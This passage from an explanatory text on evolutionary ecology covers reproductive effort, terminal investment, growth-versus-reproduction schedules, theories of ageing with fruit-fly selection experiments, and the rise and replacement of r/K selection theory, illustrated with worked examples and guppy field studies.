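| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With diminishing returns, the parent does best by holding back about a third of its resources. Raising effort from 0.68 to 1 adds 0.35 surviving offspring but eliminates the parent's 48% chance of surviving to the next year, so λ falls from 2.13 to 2.00. With accelerating returns, full effort is clearly best. The equation B′(E) = −P′(E) still has a solution, at E = 0.225, but that level of effort gives the lowest λ.

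Pianka draws the same result as a curve of present offspring against expected future offspring. If the curve bulges away from the origin, the best point lies between its ends, and the organism should breed repeatedly. If it sags towards the origin, the best point is at one end, and the organism should breed in a single "big bang". The curve's shape depends on both the gains and the losses from effort, so steeply rising harm can favour restraint even if offspring increase in direct proportion to effort.

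Diminishing returns therefore produce restraint, but only if the last bit of effort takes away more than it adds. In the example above, if a parent that did not breed had at most a 50% chance of surviving the year, instead of 90%, the last bit of effort would take away less through reduced survival than it added in offspring, and full effort would be best despite the diminishing returns. With accelerating returns, the best effort is either full effort or none. An animal that is still growing may do best to put no effort into breeding this year and full effort into it in a later year, when it is larger.

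The best effort also depends on how crowding eventually brings λ down to 1. If crowding kills only newborns, the best effort in the diminishing-returns example falls from 0.68 to about 0.19, because newborns then contribute less to λ relative to the parent's own survival. If crowding reduces the survival of newborns and adults by the same proportion, the best effort stays at 0.68.

The formula λ = B + P gives a surviving parent the same weight as one surviving offspring. When older animals have better or worse prospects than young ones, the parent's survival has to be weighted by its reproductive value. Gleeson argues that both Cole's result and Charnov and Schaffer's correction are best understood as applications of a theorem that maximizing fitness is equivalent to maximizing reproductive value. Taylor later extended Schaffer's model to organisms whose trade-off changes with age. The theorem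 needs modifying when parents care for their young for more than a year, because if this year's effort kills a parent, last year's offspring may die too.

Good evidence for accelerating returns in nature is scarce. In the 1970s William and Valentine Schaffer found that in yuccas and agaves that breed once, pollinators preferred taller flower stalks, and more of the fruit on those stalks matured. Species that breed repeatedly showed neither pattern. These patterns would favour ever-greater effort if pollinators limited the number of fruits. But later experiments on one yucca species and one agave species, which Young reviews, showed that pollinators rarely if ever limited fruit number and that the plant's own resources usually did.

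In Young's study, *L. telekii* plants with spikes twice as large set about four times as many seeds, which also looked like accelerating returns. But the tall spikes grew in wetter places, and pollinators did not limit seed numbers there either. Young concluded that the tall plants did better because they had more water. The Wytham birds with the largest clutches posed the same problem.

### Organisms that do spend everything

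Pacific salmon fit the theory well, though nobody has measured the whole curve. Donovan (2020) classes them as late reproducers. Before breeding, they stop feeding and swim up the river where they hatched. According to the Brown University notes, they put their digestive tract and much of their muscle into eggs. High levels of the stress hormone cortisol break down their tissues and suppress their immune systems, and they die soon after spawning.

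The journey may explain why. If a fish uses 60% of its reserves to reach the spawning ground, only the remaining 40% can go into eggs. A fish that stopped after using 80% of its reserves would leave half as many young as one that used everything, and would have to survive the trip back to sea and migrate again to leave more. Needing a large fixed amount of energy before laying any eggs gives accelerating returns even if every egg takes the same amount of energy. The journey can't be the full explanation, however, because Atlantic salmon also migrate up rivers and some of them survive to spawn again.

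Annual plants are the most familiar case. Putting everything into reproduction can be their best strategy even without accelerating returns, because adult survival through a drought or winter may be so low that holding anything back is pointless. But "everything" means what the plant has when it flowers. By Pianka's figures, annuals use only about 14 to 30% of their lifetime energy for reproduction. The rest goes into growing and maintaining the plant.

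In *Antechinus*, a genus of small Australian marsupials, the males die after a single mating season. Their stress hormones rise enough to cause stomach ulcers, internal bleeding and liver abscesses. The deaths follow from breeding rather than a fixed lifespan, because males kept isolated in captivity live for two to three years, while captive males that mate die as they would in the wild. Injecting males with cortisol produces the same damage.

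Competition between males could make the returns on effort accelerate here, if a male that tries slightly harder than his rivals fathers most of the young. Females also have high levels of stress hormones, but more of the hormone in their blood is bound to proteins, which makes it less harmful. Females benefit from surviving a little longer, since a mother that died straight after giving birth would lose her whole litter. The need to nurse probably explains why all-out reproduction is rare among female mammals.

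### Parents near death

Williams's argument also applies within a lifetime. A parent's effort should rise as its residual reproductive value falls, a pattern biologists call terminal investment. A parent certain to die before the next season has a P of zero whatever it does, so it should increase its effort as long as doing so produces more surviving young.

The clearest support comes from experiments that make an animal's immune system react as if it were ill. In 2006, Velando, Drummond and Torres injected blue-footed boobies, a long-lived seabird, with a substance from bacterial cell walls. Old birds then fledged more young than usual, and young birds fledged fewer. The theory predicts both results, because a young bird that recovers has many more seasons ahead of it than an old bird. In a 2004 experiment, house sparrows injected with a vaccine were more likely to replace a clutch that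 researchers had removed.

Blue tits responded the other way in an experiment published in 2000, bringing less food to their nestlings after a vaccination. This is not strong evidence against terminal investment, because a mild illness should make a parent with good prospects of breeding again cut back. Experiments that ignore age can therefore support or contradict the hypothesis depending on which birds are in the sample.

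Burying beetles raise their larvae on the carcass of a small animal. In 2009, Creighton, Heflin and Belk found that beetles first breeding at 65 days old raised larger broods than those first breeding at 28 days. Their design avoided a common bias in field studies, where old parents may do well because only the strongest individuals reach old age.

Other species show no increase late in life. Reindeer calves are heaviest when their mothers are seven, and get lighter after that. However, an old mother with fewer resources can put a larger share of them into her calf and still produce a smaller one. Old red deer on the Scottish island of Rum have fewer and lighter calves than expected for their weight but suckle them for longer at a time, and old rhesus macaques have lighter infants but spend more time in contact with them. These animals may be making a greater effort with a failing body, although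 time spent suckling or holding an infant is only a rough measure of effort.

A 2017 study of California oaks examined the share of resources that the trees used for reproduction. As the trees approached death, their condition declined, and they did not put a growing share of their remaining resources into acorns.

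## Growth, repair and ageing, 1957 to the 1990s

The models of optimal effort treat whatever an organism does not devote to offspring as a contribution to its survival. In practice, it can also use its resources to build a larger body, which can produce more offspring later, or to repair the body it has. Growth explains why a salmon spends years at sea before its only spawning. The limits on repair explain why old reindeer and red deer have failing bodies.

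### When to stop growing

Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time*, worked out the best schedule for a plant with a limited growing season. The plant can turn the sugar its leaves make into either seeds or more leaves, stems and roots. Cohen found that if the season's length is fixed, the plant should put everything into growth until a certain day and then switch abruptly and entirely to seeds.

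For example, suppose a plant weighs one gram at the start of a 100-day season and makes 5% of its weight in new material each day, compounded continuously.

| Day of the switch | Weight of the plant (g) | Seeds by day 100 (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 7.4 | 22.2 |
| 60 | 20.1 | 40.2 |
| 80 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| 90 | 90.0 | 45.0 |
| 95 | 115.6 | 28.9 |

The best day to switch is day 80. A gram of new leaf and stem makes 0.05 grams of seed a day for the rest of the season. With more than 20 days left, that adds up to more than the gram of seed the plant could have made instead, and with fewer it adds up to less. The comparison is the same for every gram, so the plant gains nothing by doing both at once. If it divided its production evenly between growth and seeds all season, it would make only 11.2 grams of seed.

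Waiting is worthwhile because growth compounds. A gram of plant grows to 54.6 grams by day 80 and then makes the same weight of seeds by day 100, while a gram of seed made on day 0 doesn't grow at all. Over the whole season, the plant puts about half of its production into seeds, even though it makes only seeds for the last 20 days.

Cohen's formula for the switching day is

t = T + r/R − 1/(RL)

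where T is the length of the season, R is what a gram of leaf produces per day, L is the share of the plant's weight that is leaf, and r is the share of leaf weight that the plant can move into seeds at the end. In the example, RL is 0.05 and r is zero, so the switch comes 1/0.05 = 20 days before the season ends. If half of the plant is leaf and it can recover 40% of the leaf weight, the best day moves to 84.

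An annual plant's seeds don't germinate until the next season, so making them late in the current one has no drawback. In longer-lived organisms a delay matters more, because offspring born earlier contribute more to later generations when the population is growing. Suppose a fish that breeds only once would produce 50% more eggs after another year at sea. If it has a 70% chance of surviving that year, waiting multiplies its expected number of eggs by 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. Selection then favours waiting only if the population is growing by less than 5% a year.

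*Optimal allocation of energy to growth and reproduction* (1986) extended this reasoning to animals that breed repeatedly. In a steady population with a constant risk of death, an animal should keep growing as long as one more gram of body would add more than one gram to its total production over the adult life it can expect. If an animal weighing w grams produces 4√w grams of new tissue a year, an extra gram of body adds 2/√w grams to its yearly production. An animal that can expect five more years should stop growing at 100 grams, and one that can expect two should stop at 16. Animals in more dangerous places should therefore mature sooner and at a smaller size.

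### What makes the switch gradual

Many organisms keep growing after they mature, often until they die. *Seasonality in offspring value* (Ejsmond, 2015) lists water fleas, clams, fish, amphibians, reptiles and many perennial plants as examples. The classic models, which leave out the seasons, predict a single irreversible switch from growth to reproduction and allow growth after maturity only under fairly specific conditions.

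Natural selection can favour growth over further reproduction when extra reproductive effort brings diminishing returns. A water flea, for example, carries its eggs in a brood chamber of limited size, so once the chamber is full, any spare energy is better used for growth.

Seasons can also have this effect. In *Optimal individual growth and reproduction in perennial species with indeterminate growth*, Kozłowski and Uchmanski studied organisms that live through several seasons. Tissue that such an organism adds in spring can produce offspring that year and in later years, so the organism can do best by growing first each year and then breeding. If measured only once a year, it would appear to grow and breed at the same time, even though it switched abruptly from growth to breeding every summer.

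Cohen found that the switch should also be gradual if the length of the season is unpredictable, and more gradual the more the length varies. But Amir and Cohen (1990), in *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants*, found that an abrupt switch remains best in a variable environment if selection maximizes the average yearly seed yield.

That condition may not hold. Suppose the season in the example lasts either 60 or 100 days, with equal probability. Switching on day 80 gives the highest average yield, 27.3 grams, but produces no seeds in a short season. The first short season would therefore wipe out the type unless some older seeds had stayed dormant in the soil. A plant that switches on day 40 averages only 14.8 grams, but it produces 7.4 grams even in a short season.

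### Why selection weakens with age

In the nineteenth century August Weismann, a German biologist, suggested that ageing evolved to remove worn-out individuals and make room for the young. His theory has the same problem as Wynne-Edwards's theory of restraint, since an individual that did not age would leave more descendants than neighbours that did. It also assumes that nature would otherwise be full of frail old animals, but Rauser, Mueller and colleagues point out in *Evolution of Aging and Late Life* that disease, hunger, predators, accidents and bad weather kill most wild animals before they have aged much.

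The British biologist Peter Medawar based his explanation of ageing on these early deaths. If 70% of adults survive each year regardless of age, fewer than 3% are alive after ten years. A gene that does harm only after that point affects very few of its carriers, and most of them have already passed it on. J. B. S. Haldane had used similar reasoning in 1941 to explain why Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease, is more common than many other genetic diseases. It usually appears in middle age, after most carriers have had their children.

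William Hamilton, a British theorist, made the argument exact in 1966. For any age a, he added up the offspring still to come, discounted as in the Euler–Lotka equation:

s(a) = Σ λ⁻ˣ lₓ mₓ, for all ages x above a

A small proportional change in survival just after age a changes the population's growth rate in proportion to s(a)/T, where T is the average generation length.

For the early breeder in the first section's life table, s is 1 before she first breeds, 0.5 after age one, 0.125 after age two and zero after age three. A gene that reduces first-year survival by 1% lowers the growth factor by about 0.6%. The same reduction between ages two and three lowers it by less than 0.1%, and a gene that kills every female after her last brood has no effect on it. If newborn deaths keep the population steady, s is 0.71 after age one and 0.29 after age two, so selection weakens more slowly with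 age.

Annette Baudisch, a demographer, objects that Hamilton picked one of several reasonable ways to measure a change in survival, and that non-ageing species could evolve. Rauser and colleagues reply that Hamilton's measure is the one that appears in the equations for whether a gene spreads. They add that no well-attested laboratory study has found an insect or vertebrate species that does not age. Some fish seem not to age in the wild, but death rates rise with age when researchers keep fish in the laboratory until they all die.

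Medawar concluded that mutations with harmful effects late in life would accumulate because selection is too weak to remove them. In 1957, George C. Williams argued that selection could favour such mutations if they also helped early in life. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy. Williams's hypothetical example was a gene that helps harden bones in the young and later hardens the arteries.

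Suppose that in the doubling population a gene gives each one-year-old 0.6 extra daughters but kills every carrier before age three. Carriers' lifetime offspring fall from 3.5 to 2.8, but their growth factor rises from 2 to 2.04, so the gene spreads. If newborn deaths kept the population steady, the gene would disappear, because selection would favour the type with more lifetime offspring.

### The disposable soma

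In 1977 Thomas Kirkwood proposed a more specific version of this trade-off. Egg and sperm cells have to stay in good condition from one generation to the next, but the rest of the body, which biologists call the soma, only needs to last until something else is likely to have killed the animal. Repairing it takes resources that could have gone into offspring. Kirkwood called this the disposable soma theory. Williams's theory is broader because it also covers a gene that increases egg production early in life and reduces it later without affecting repair.

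In an invented example, an animal that does no repair has ten offspring a year, and each tenth of its resources spent on repair reduces that number by one. The last three columns show the expected number of offspring over its adult life, depending on the share of adults that escape fatal accidents each year.

| Share spent on repair | Years the body lasts | 50% escape accidents | 70% escape | 90% escape |
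|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 13.5 | 15.3 | 17.1 |
| 20% | 5 | 15.5 | 22.2 | 32.8 |
| 30% | 10 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 45.6 |
| 40% | 20 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 52.7 |
| 50% | No limit | 10.0 | 16.7 | 50.0 |

In the 70% column, raising repair from 30% to 50% of resources would make the body last forever but would add only about 0.1 breeding years on average, because an accident nearly always kills the animal before a body with 30% repair wears out. It would also cut offspring from seven a year to five. The best amount of repair rises as the environment gets safer, and if accidents are rare enough, perfect repair produces the most offspring. If 95% of adults escaped accidents each year, perfect repair would give 100 lifetime offspring, compared with 77 for a body that lasts 20 years.

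These figures assume that newborn deaths keep the population steady. If crowding instead kills the same proportion of animals at every age, extra accidents that strike at every age only replace deaths from crowding, and the best amount of repair stays the same.

Experiments on accidental death have given mixed results. Stearns, Ackermann and colleagues (2000), in *Experimental evolution of aging, growth, and reproduction in fruitflies*, killed adult flies at a high rate in some populations and a low rate in others. The flies in the high-mortality populations evolved shorter lives and an earlier peak in egg-laying, and emerged as adults sooner and smaller, as the growth models also predict. Guppies that David Reznick and his colleagues exposed to more predators also evolved faster early life histories, but did not start to age earlier. This might be because crowding affects guppies differently,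 or because of other features of their biology.

The theory also makes a prediction about organisms that reproduce by splitting in two. If the halves are identical, neither is a disposable parent, and damage that built up in both would eventually wipe out the line, so Rauser and colleagues expect such organisms not to age. Researchers later found that *E. coli*, which had looked like an example, sometimes splits into unequal halves and can age.

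### Breeding from old flies

The most direct test of these theories is to change the age at which selection is strong. Several researchers had tried this by the early 1980s, but their results were inconsistent and most had not used replicate populations. Rose repeated the experiment with replicates in *Laboratory Evolution of Postponed Senescence in Drosophila Melanogaster* (1984).

Rose used fruit flies from a Massachusetts orchard stock that had been kept in the laboratory for more than 100 generations. Each generation took two weeks, so nothing that happened to a fly after day 14 affected how many descendants it left. He kept five populations on that schedule. In five others he discarded the early eggs and bred only from older females, gradually raising the age to ten weeks. These flies could mate at any time, but only those still alive and fertile late in life contributed to the next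 generation.

The first comparison covered three populations of each kind, after more than 15 generations of selection. The late-breeding flies lived longer on average and laid fewer eggs when young, as Williams's theory predicts. In one later test, late-breeding females lived an average of 48.6 days, compared with 36.6 for control females, and late-breeding males lived 48.0 days, compared with 31.8 for control males. Without food, the late-breeding females survived 48 hours, compared with 34 for the control females.

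Leo Luckinbill and his colleagues got essentially the same result with different flies in the same year. After more than 35 years of selection, their late-breeding flies live about 40 to 50% longer than controls and still lay fewer eggs early in life, according to *Evolution of longevity improves immunity in Drosophila*.

These experiments show that ageing can evolve quickly, but not whether Medawar's or Williams's mechanism is responsible, because late breeding should select against both kinds of gene. In *A test of evolutionary theories of senescence* (1980), Rose and Charlesworth found evidence for Williams's mechanism and none for Medawar's. Sgrò and Partridge (1999) found that reproduction in flies causes a delayed wave of deaths at the age when death rates start to climb steeply. They concluded that ageing evolved mainly because early reproduction does damage.

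Medawar's mechanism also has some support. For more than 100 generations, Laurence Mueller prevented flies from breeding late in life, and their ability to lay eggs at later ages declined. It recovered when he crossed separate populations, which suggests that each had accumulated different harmful mutations that genes from the other could mask. Both mechanisms probably contribute to ageing, but only Williams's requires a trade-off between early offspring and long life.

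### Longer life without fewer eggs

The main objection to the trade-off is that flies can sometimes live longer without laying fewer eggs. Rose's populations became the best-known example. Within a few years of the first comparison, most tests no longer showed a clear difference in early egg-laying. In *The Genomic Basis of Postponed Senescence in Drosophila melanogaster*, Carnes, Campbell and colleagues (2015) found that after more than 170 generations of selection, the late-breeding lines lived 70% longer than the controls and were more productive at all ages.

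*Parallel adaptive responses to postponed reproduction increase lifespan and immune defense* (Gamboa-Santarosa, Crestani and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the experiment, with ten late-breeding populations and ten controls, all descended from the same orchard flies. After 20 generations the late-breeding flies lived longer, laid more eggs at every age, and were better at surviving starvation, drying out and a fungal infection. Researchers have also found dozens of single genes that lengthen a fly's life when switched off or made more active.

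*Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* replies that many reports of long-lived mutants never measured reproduction or other aspects of early fitness, and that other laboratories have not repeated many of the results. These are fair criticisms of the mutant studies, but they do not apply to the selection experiments, which counted eggs.

Gamboa-Santarosa and colleagues suggest that diet could explain the difference from Rose's first result, because they fed their flies yeast, which can lessen the drop in early egg-laying. Their late-breeding flies were also heavier and took longer to develop, so they may have had more resources for both eggs and repair. Slow development is a serious disadvantage on a two-week schedule, since a fly that emerges a day late has a day less to feed and mature before laying the eggs that are kept for the next generation. Daily egg counts don't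 measure this disadvantage because they begin after the flies become adults.

Linnen, Tatar and Promislow (2001) raised a different objection in *Cultural artifacts*. Flies on a short laboratory schedule may accumulate mutations that act late in life, so breeding from old flies may only restore the vigour their ancestors lost. Rauser and colleagues accept that laboratory populations do not represent wild ones, and compare them to particles in an accelerator, where researchers push natural processes to extremes. The 70% increase is therefore a poor guide to how much longer wild flies could live.

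The best evidence that long life has a drawback comes from reversing the selection. In 2008 researchers returned descendants of Rose's late-breeding flies to the two-week schedule. According to Gamboa-Santarosa and colleagues, these populations quickly came to resemble the short-lived controls in their traits and across their genomes. If long life had no drawback, the flies should have lost it only slowly, as late-acting mutations built up again.

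## r and K selection and what replaced it, 1967 to the present

In the earlier examples, the best levels of reproductive effort and repair depended on the ages at which organisms die from crowding. In 1967 the American ecologists Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson proposed crowding as the main reason organisms evolve differently in different places. They argued that selection favours fast multiplication in an empty habitat and persistence in a full one.

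Their argument uses the logistic equation, which Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838 to describe growth that slows as a population gets larger:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Growth per head is r(1 − N/K), where N is the number of individuals, r is the growth rate per head when the population is uncrowded, and K is the population size at which growth stops. A population with r = 1 multiplies by about 2.7 a year while it has plenty of room. Growth per head falls to half of r when the population reaches half of K.

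MacArthur and Wilson imagined colonists arriving on an island with abundant food, where the type that multiplies fastest spreads. Once the island is full and food is scarce, the type that can still replace itself takes over. They called the first process r selection and the second K selection. The same reasoning applies on the mainland, where storms or hard winters may keep some populations well below K. Reznick, Bryant and Bashey (2002), in *r- and K-Selection Revisited*, note that MacArthur and Wilson gave only one paragraph to the traits that would evolve. MacArthur and Wilson expected r selection to favour gathering food quickly and turning it into offspring, and K selection to favour using food efficiently.

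Suppose a fast type has r = 1.0 and K = 500, a slow type has r = 0.5 and K = 1,000, and both respond to the total number of animals on the island.

| Total number of animals | Growth per head, fast type | Growth per head, slow type |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 333 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 800 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | 0 |

If a few of each type arrive together, the fast type's share rises until the total population reaches about 333, then falls. At 500, the fast type only replaces itself, while the slow type is still growing. The island ends up with 1,000 slow animals and no fast ones, however large the fast type's early lead was. But if predators or bad weather hold the total at 100, the ratio of fast to slow animals rises by about 42% a year. In Roughgarden's genetic model (*Density‐Dependent Natural Selection*, 1971), mild environments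 similarly favour a high K at the expense of r, and harsh seasonal ones favour the reverse.

This example doesn't specify how much effort either type puts into reproduction. The slow type might do well in a crowd because it has a few well-fed young, because it needs less food, or because it is better at taking food from others.

The example also assumes that a type with a higher r must have a lower K. Travis, Bassar and colleagues (2023), in *Density-Dependent Selection*, show that this is true only under certain conditions. They consider an animal that eats a food supply which regrows, and derive both quantities from the way it feeds:

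r = eaF − d and K = g(eaF − d)/(ea²F)

Here a is the animal's feeding rate, e is its efficiency at turning food into offspring and d is its death rate. F is the amount of food in a habitat with none of these animals, and g is how fast the food regrows. The table uses invented values of F = 1,000, g = 1, a = 0.01, e = 0.1 and d = 0.5 for the original type.

| Type | r | K | Food left when numbers are steady |
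|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 50 | 500 |
| Twice as efficient | 1.50 | 75 | 250 |
| Half the death rate | 0.75 | 75 | 250 |
| Feeds twice as fast | 1.50 | 37.5 | 250 |

Greater efficiency and a lower death rate each raise both r and K. Only faster feeding raises r and lowers K. The faster feeder outcompetes the original type even in a full habitat, because it leaves 250 units of food and the original type needs 500 to replace itself. Crowding can therefore favour a type that takes more from its surroundings, even though the population ends up smaller. The laboratory bacteria that outcompete their ancestors but yield fewer cells may be a real example.

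### Pianka's list

In 1970 Pianka extended the theory to life histories with a table that he had drawn up for an elementary class at the University of Texas. These are some of its entries:

| | r selection | K selection |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Variable or unpredictable | Fairly constant or predictable |
| Deaths | Often catastrophic, whatever the density | More dependent on density |
| Development | Rapid | Slow |
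| First breeding | Early | Delayed |
| Body size | Small | Large |
| Number of breeding attempts | One | Several |
| Length of life | Short | Long |

MacArthur and Wilson had made a claim about which type natural selection favors at a given population density. With Pianka's list, biologists could label a whole species "r-selected" or "K-selected" from its size and breeding schedule, without finding out how crowded it was.

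Reznick and colleagues give the example of Derickson's 1976 study of two American lizard species. One matures earlier and lays more clutches a season, so Derickson classed it as r-selected and predicted that it would have more food available, store more fat and be worse at extracting energy from its food. Most of his predictions held, but he had little evidence about how much food each species had and none about whether crowding limited either population. Predators could have produced the same differences.

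The list also doesn't follow from MacArthur and Wilson's argument. Its r column has some support, since Charnov and Schaffer's condition implies that selection more readily favours breeding only once when a population is growing fast. The K column is harder to justify, because crowding favours low effort only when it mainly harms the young. In the earlier example of optimal effort, crowding lowered the best effort when it killed only newborns, but not when it affected all ages equally.

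Mueller (1991), in *Ecological determinants of life-history evolution*, objects that crowding doesn't by itself favour delayed or repeated breeding, and that it can lead to either larger or smaller bodies. A female that waits may die before she breeds, so waiting has to bring some gain, as it did for the late breeders in the first section, who had more daughters in total. *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* adds that the traits in the r column can also evolve in a stable population if many animals die and crowding reduces either the survival of the young or the fecundity of adults.

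### Fruit flies at low and high density

Early tests of the theory compared wild populations that probably differed in density but could also differ in many other ways. In 1978 Mueller started an experiment with fruit flies that all came from one source population. He kept three populations at 50 breeding adults each, with plenty of room for the larvae, and three at about 1,000 adults, with both larvae and adults severely crowded.

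After eight generations, which took a few months, Mueller and Francisco Ayala measured how fast each population grew at different densities. Flies from crowded populations had the higher growth rate per head at 750 or 1,000 adults, while flies from uncrowded populations had the higher rate at 10 adults. This was the trade-off between r and K that MacArthur and Wilson's theory depended on.

The researchers then looked for the traits responsible. After about 30 generations, the two groups did not differ in adult survival or egg-laying at low density, but larvae from the crowded populations survived crowding better and grew into larger adults. They survived better partly because fewer of them pupated on the surface of the food, where many die. They also fed faster. In contests for food against a standard strain, they scored 1.14 on average, compared with 0.72 for larvae from the uncrowded populations.

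However, the faster feeders needed more food to reach the pupal stage. Mueller suggests that they use more energy on activity and that food passes through them too quickly to be fully digested. Crowding therefore produced better competitors that used food less efficiently, whereas MacArthur and Wilson had expected greater efficiency. The flies also did not evolve the slow life history in Pianka's list.

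The design had two problems. Populations of 50 flies become inbred, which could have made the uncrowded flies do badly in a crowd. The uncrowded flies also bred at three to six days old, while the crowded ones could breed for as long as they lived, so some differences might have come from the age at breeding.

Mueller, Guo and Ayala addressed the first problem in *Density-Dependent Natural Selection and Trade-Offs in Life History Traits* (1991). They took samples from six populations that had spent nearly 200 generations at low density and put them in crowded cultures. Three of the six populations came from crosses between the original uncrowded populations, which restored some of the genetic variation lost to inbreeding. After 25 generations, the crowded populations had higher growth rates at high density and lower growth rates at low density than populations that had stayed uncrowded. Inbreeding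 can't easily explain this difference, but age at breeding had again changed along with density.

Other experiments gave different results. Leo Luckinbill found that strains of *E. coli* with higher growth rates also reached higher densities, so there was no trade-off. Fruit flies that evolved in crowded cultures usually took longer to develop, but they developed faster in experiments with a different amount of food per fly. Pitcher-plant mosquitoes from crowded wild populations were better competitors than those from sparse ones, but had the same life histories. Crowding clearly causes selection, and its most consistent effect in fruit flies is to make larvae better competitors.

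### Deaths at different ages

By the 1990s few specialists used the r and K scheme to explain life histories. Stephen Stearns reviewed it in 1992 and called it "suggestive and influential but incorrect". He counted an average of 42 references to it a year between 1977 and 1982, and 16 a year between 1984 and 1989.

Many species didn't fit the r/K scheme. Rethink Priorities' *Life history classification* gives the example of marine turtles, which live a long time but lay many eggs. A larger problem was that the scheme attributed life histories to crowding alone, when predators and variable weather could matter as much. Researchers had also often treated a match between a few traits and a rough description of the habitat as proof, without measuring what limited the population.

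The theory that replaced r and K selection starts from the ages at which animals die. In the earlier example with diminishing returns, the best effort was 0.68. If predators eat half of the newborns, the best effort falls to 0.43, because breeding produces fewer surviving young and the parent's own survival is worth more by comparison. If they instead eat half of the adults that would have survived the year, full effort becomes best. If they eat half of both, the best effort stays at 0.68.

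Models that track every age give the same general result. Extra deaths among adults favour earlier breeding and greater effort, and extra deaths among the young favour the opposite. The cause in these predictions is mortality, which researchers can measure and change.

### The guppies of Trinidad

David Reznick and his colleagues tested the predictions in the streams of Trinidad's Northern Range. Downstream, guppies live with pike cichlids and other large fish that eat adults. Waterfalls keep these predators out of the upper streams, where the only fish that preys on guppies is a killifish that eats mainly young ones. The downstream guppies mature earlier, breed more often and have more but smaller offspring. These differences persist when researchers raise guppies from both places in the laboratory, so they are at least partly genetic. Guppies on the northern slope of the mountains show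 the same pattern, although nearly all the predator species there are different.

The researchers then moved guppies from downstream sites to upper streams that had no guppies. If adult deaths had caused the fast life history, the transplanted fish should have evolved a slower one. The best-known of these experiments lasted 11 years and showed significant evolution in a wild population (Sridhar 2017, *Revisiting Reznick et al. 1990*, an interview with Reznick). Repeated transplants also produced changes in the predicted direction.

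Gordon (2017), in *Predator-induced Contemporary Evolution, Phenotypic Plasticity, and the Evolution of Reaction Norms*, reports on guppies nine years, or 13 to 27 generations, after another transplant. The researchers raised transplanted and ancestral guppies under the same conditions to separate evolution from the direct effects of a new stream. The two groups differed in litter size and offspring weight, and in how much both traits changed with food supply.

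Fewer adult deaths seemed to explain all of this until the team marked and recaptured wild guppies to measure death rates. Death rates were higher at downstream sites, but by about the same amount for fish of every size. By the reasoning in the last subsection, an equal increase should not have changed the best reproductive effort.

The team also used its field data to simulate small populations in their own streams and in each other's. Each simulated population began with 150 fish.

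| Guppies from | Stream | Populations extinct within three years | Average size of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream | Downstream | 4 of 20 | 97 |
| Downstream | Upstream | 0 of 9 | Over 1,000 within a year |
| Upstream | Upstream | 0 of 20 | 320 |
| Upstream | Downstream | 15 of 20 | 11 |

The downstream fish multiplied faster in both places. If population growth rates in these simulations measured fitness, the slow life history could not have evolved upstream, yet it did evolve in the transplanted populations.

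Crowding can resolve both puzzles. The simulations left it out, and in a later analysis that included it, the two life histories were equally fit, each in its own environment. If crowding kills mainly the young, it also changes the effect of an equal increase in deaths at every age. In the effort example, the best effort with such crowding was 0.19. If predators then halve survival at every age, the population thins out, fewer newborns die from crowding, and the best effort rises to 0.64.

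Upstream sites are more crowded. Reznick and colleagues found that downstream sites had only a quarter as much guppy biomass per unit area of stream. The downstream sites also got more light and grew more algae, so each fish had more food and less competition for it. Some wide upstream sites with few predators also get plenty of light, and guppies grow faster there, which suggests that food matters independently of predators.

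Travis and colleagues cite a 2019 study of transplanted guppies in which males evolved later maturity only after their populations had become dense. The predators were absent from the first day, so their absence alone does not seem to have been enough to cause the change. The delay is weak evidence by itself, since evolution takes time whatever its cause, but guppies from dense populations are also better competitors, which supports a role for crowding. The transplants show that a slower life history can evolve within years, although they changed predation, crowding and food together.

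### Fast and slow species

Although Pianka's explanation failed, many of the traits in his list occur together. Mice mature early, have large litters and die young, while elephants mature late, have one calf at a time and live for decades. Biologists call this pattern the fast–slow continuum. Travis and colleagues think Pianka's list describes a species' position on this continuum better than it describes the effects of population density.

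Some of the pattern is arithmetic. In a steady population, new adults must replace those that die. If 90% of adults survive each year, the population can add only one recruit a year for every ten adults, and if 30% survive, it can add seven. A long-lived species must therefore either have few young, as elephants do, or lose most of them, as turtles do. So a low birth rate in a long-lived species doesn't prove that breeding more would shorten the parents' lives. The continuum also compares species, and within one species fast and slow individuals may be about equally fit.

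A single scale leaves out much of the variation in life histories. Philip Grime proposed in 1977 that plants vary between three extremes: quick colonists of disturbed ground, strong competitors, and species that tolerate harsh conditions. *Contrasting patterns of density‐dependent selection at different life stages* (2020) argues that crowding can create more than one fast–slow scale, because it may affect the young in one species and the adults in another.

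### When numbers rise and fall

More recent theory again accounts for crowding, but without Pianka's list, and covers populations that never settle at K. Suppose that every few years a storm kills 90% of both the fast and slow types on the island. To recover, a population has to grow tenfold before the next storm, so its numbers must stay low enough, on average, to leave room for that growth. The table shows the average population each type would maintain alone on the island.

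| Years between storms | Fast type (r = 1.0, K = 500) | Slow type (r = 0.5, K = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 270 | 79 |
| 7 | 336 | 342 |
| 10 | 385 | 539 |
| 20 | 442 | 770 |

When the two types share the island, the one with the higher average takes over. If slow animals arrive on an island of fast ones with storms every ten years, they meet an average crowd of 385. They could hold steady in a crowd of 539, so they increase. With storms every five years, the fast type wins, and the slow type would have trouble surviving even on its own. The switch comes at a little under seven years. (The storms don't have to be regular, as long as they kill both types in the same proportion.)

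Travis and colleagues give the general principle that selection favours the type with the largest average population when every type crowds the others equally. The faster feeder in the earlier example doesn't meet that condition, since each animal takes more food than its rivals do, and it wins with a smaller population. Even when the principle holds, the best reproductive effort depends on how crowding and bad years affect survival and fecundity. In simulations by Tim Benton and Alastair Grant, effort tended to fall when crowding and bad years both reduced survival, and to rise when they both reduced fecundity.

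Field studies have found selection that changes with population density, and some of it looks like r and K selection. Great tits that lay large clutches do best when the population is small, and those that lay small clutches do best when it is large. Side-blotched lizards come in an orange-throated form that lays many eggs and a yellow-throated form that lays large ones. The orange form has the advantage at low density and the yellow form at high density.

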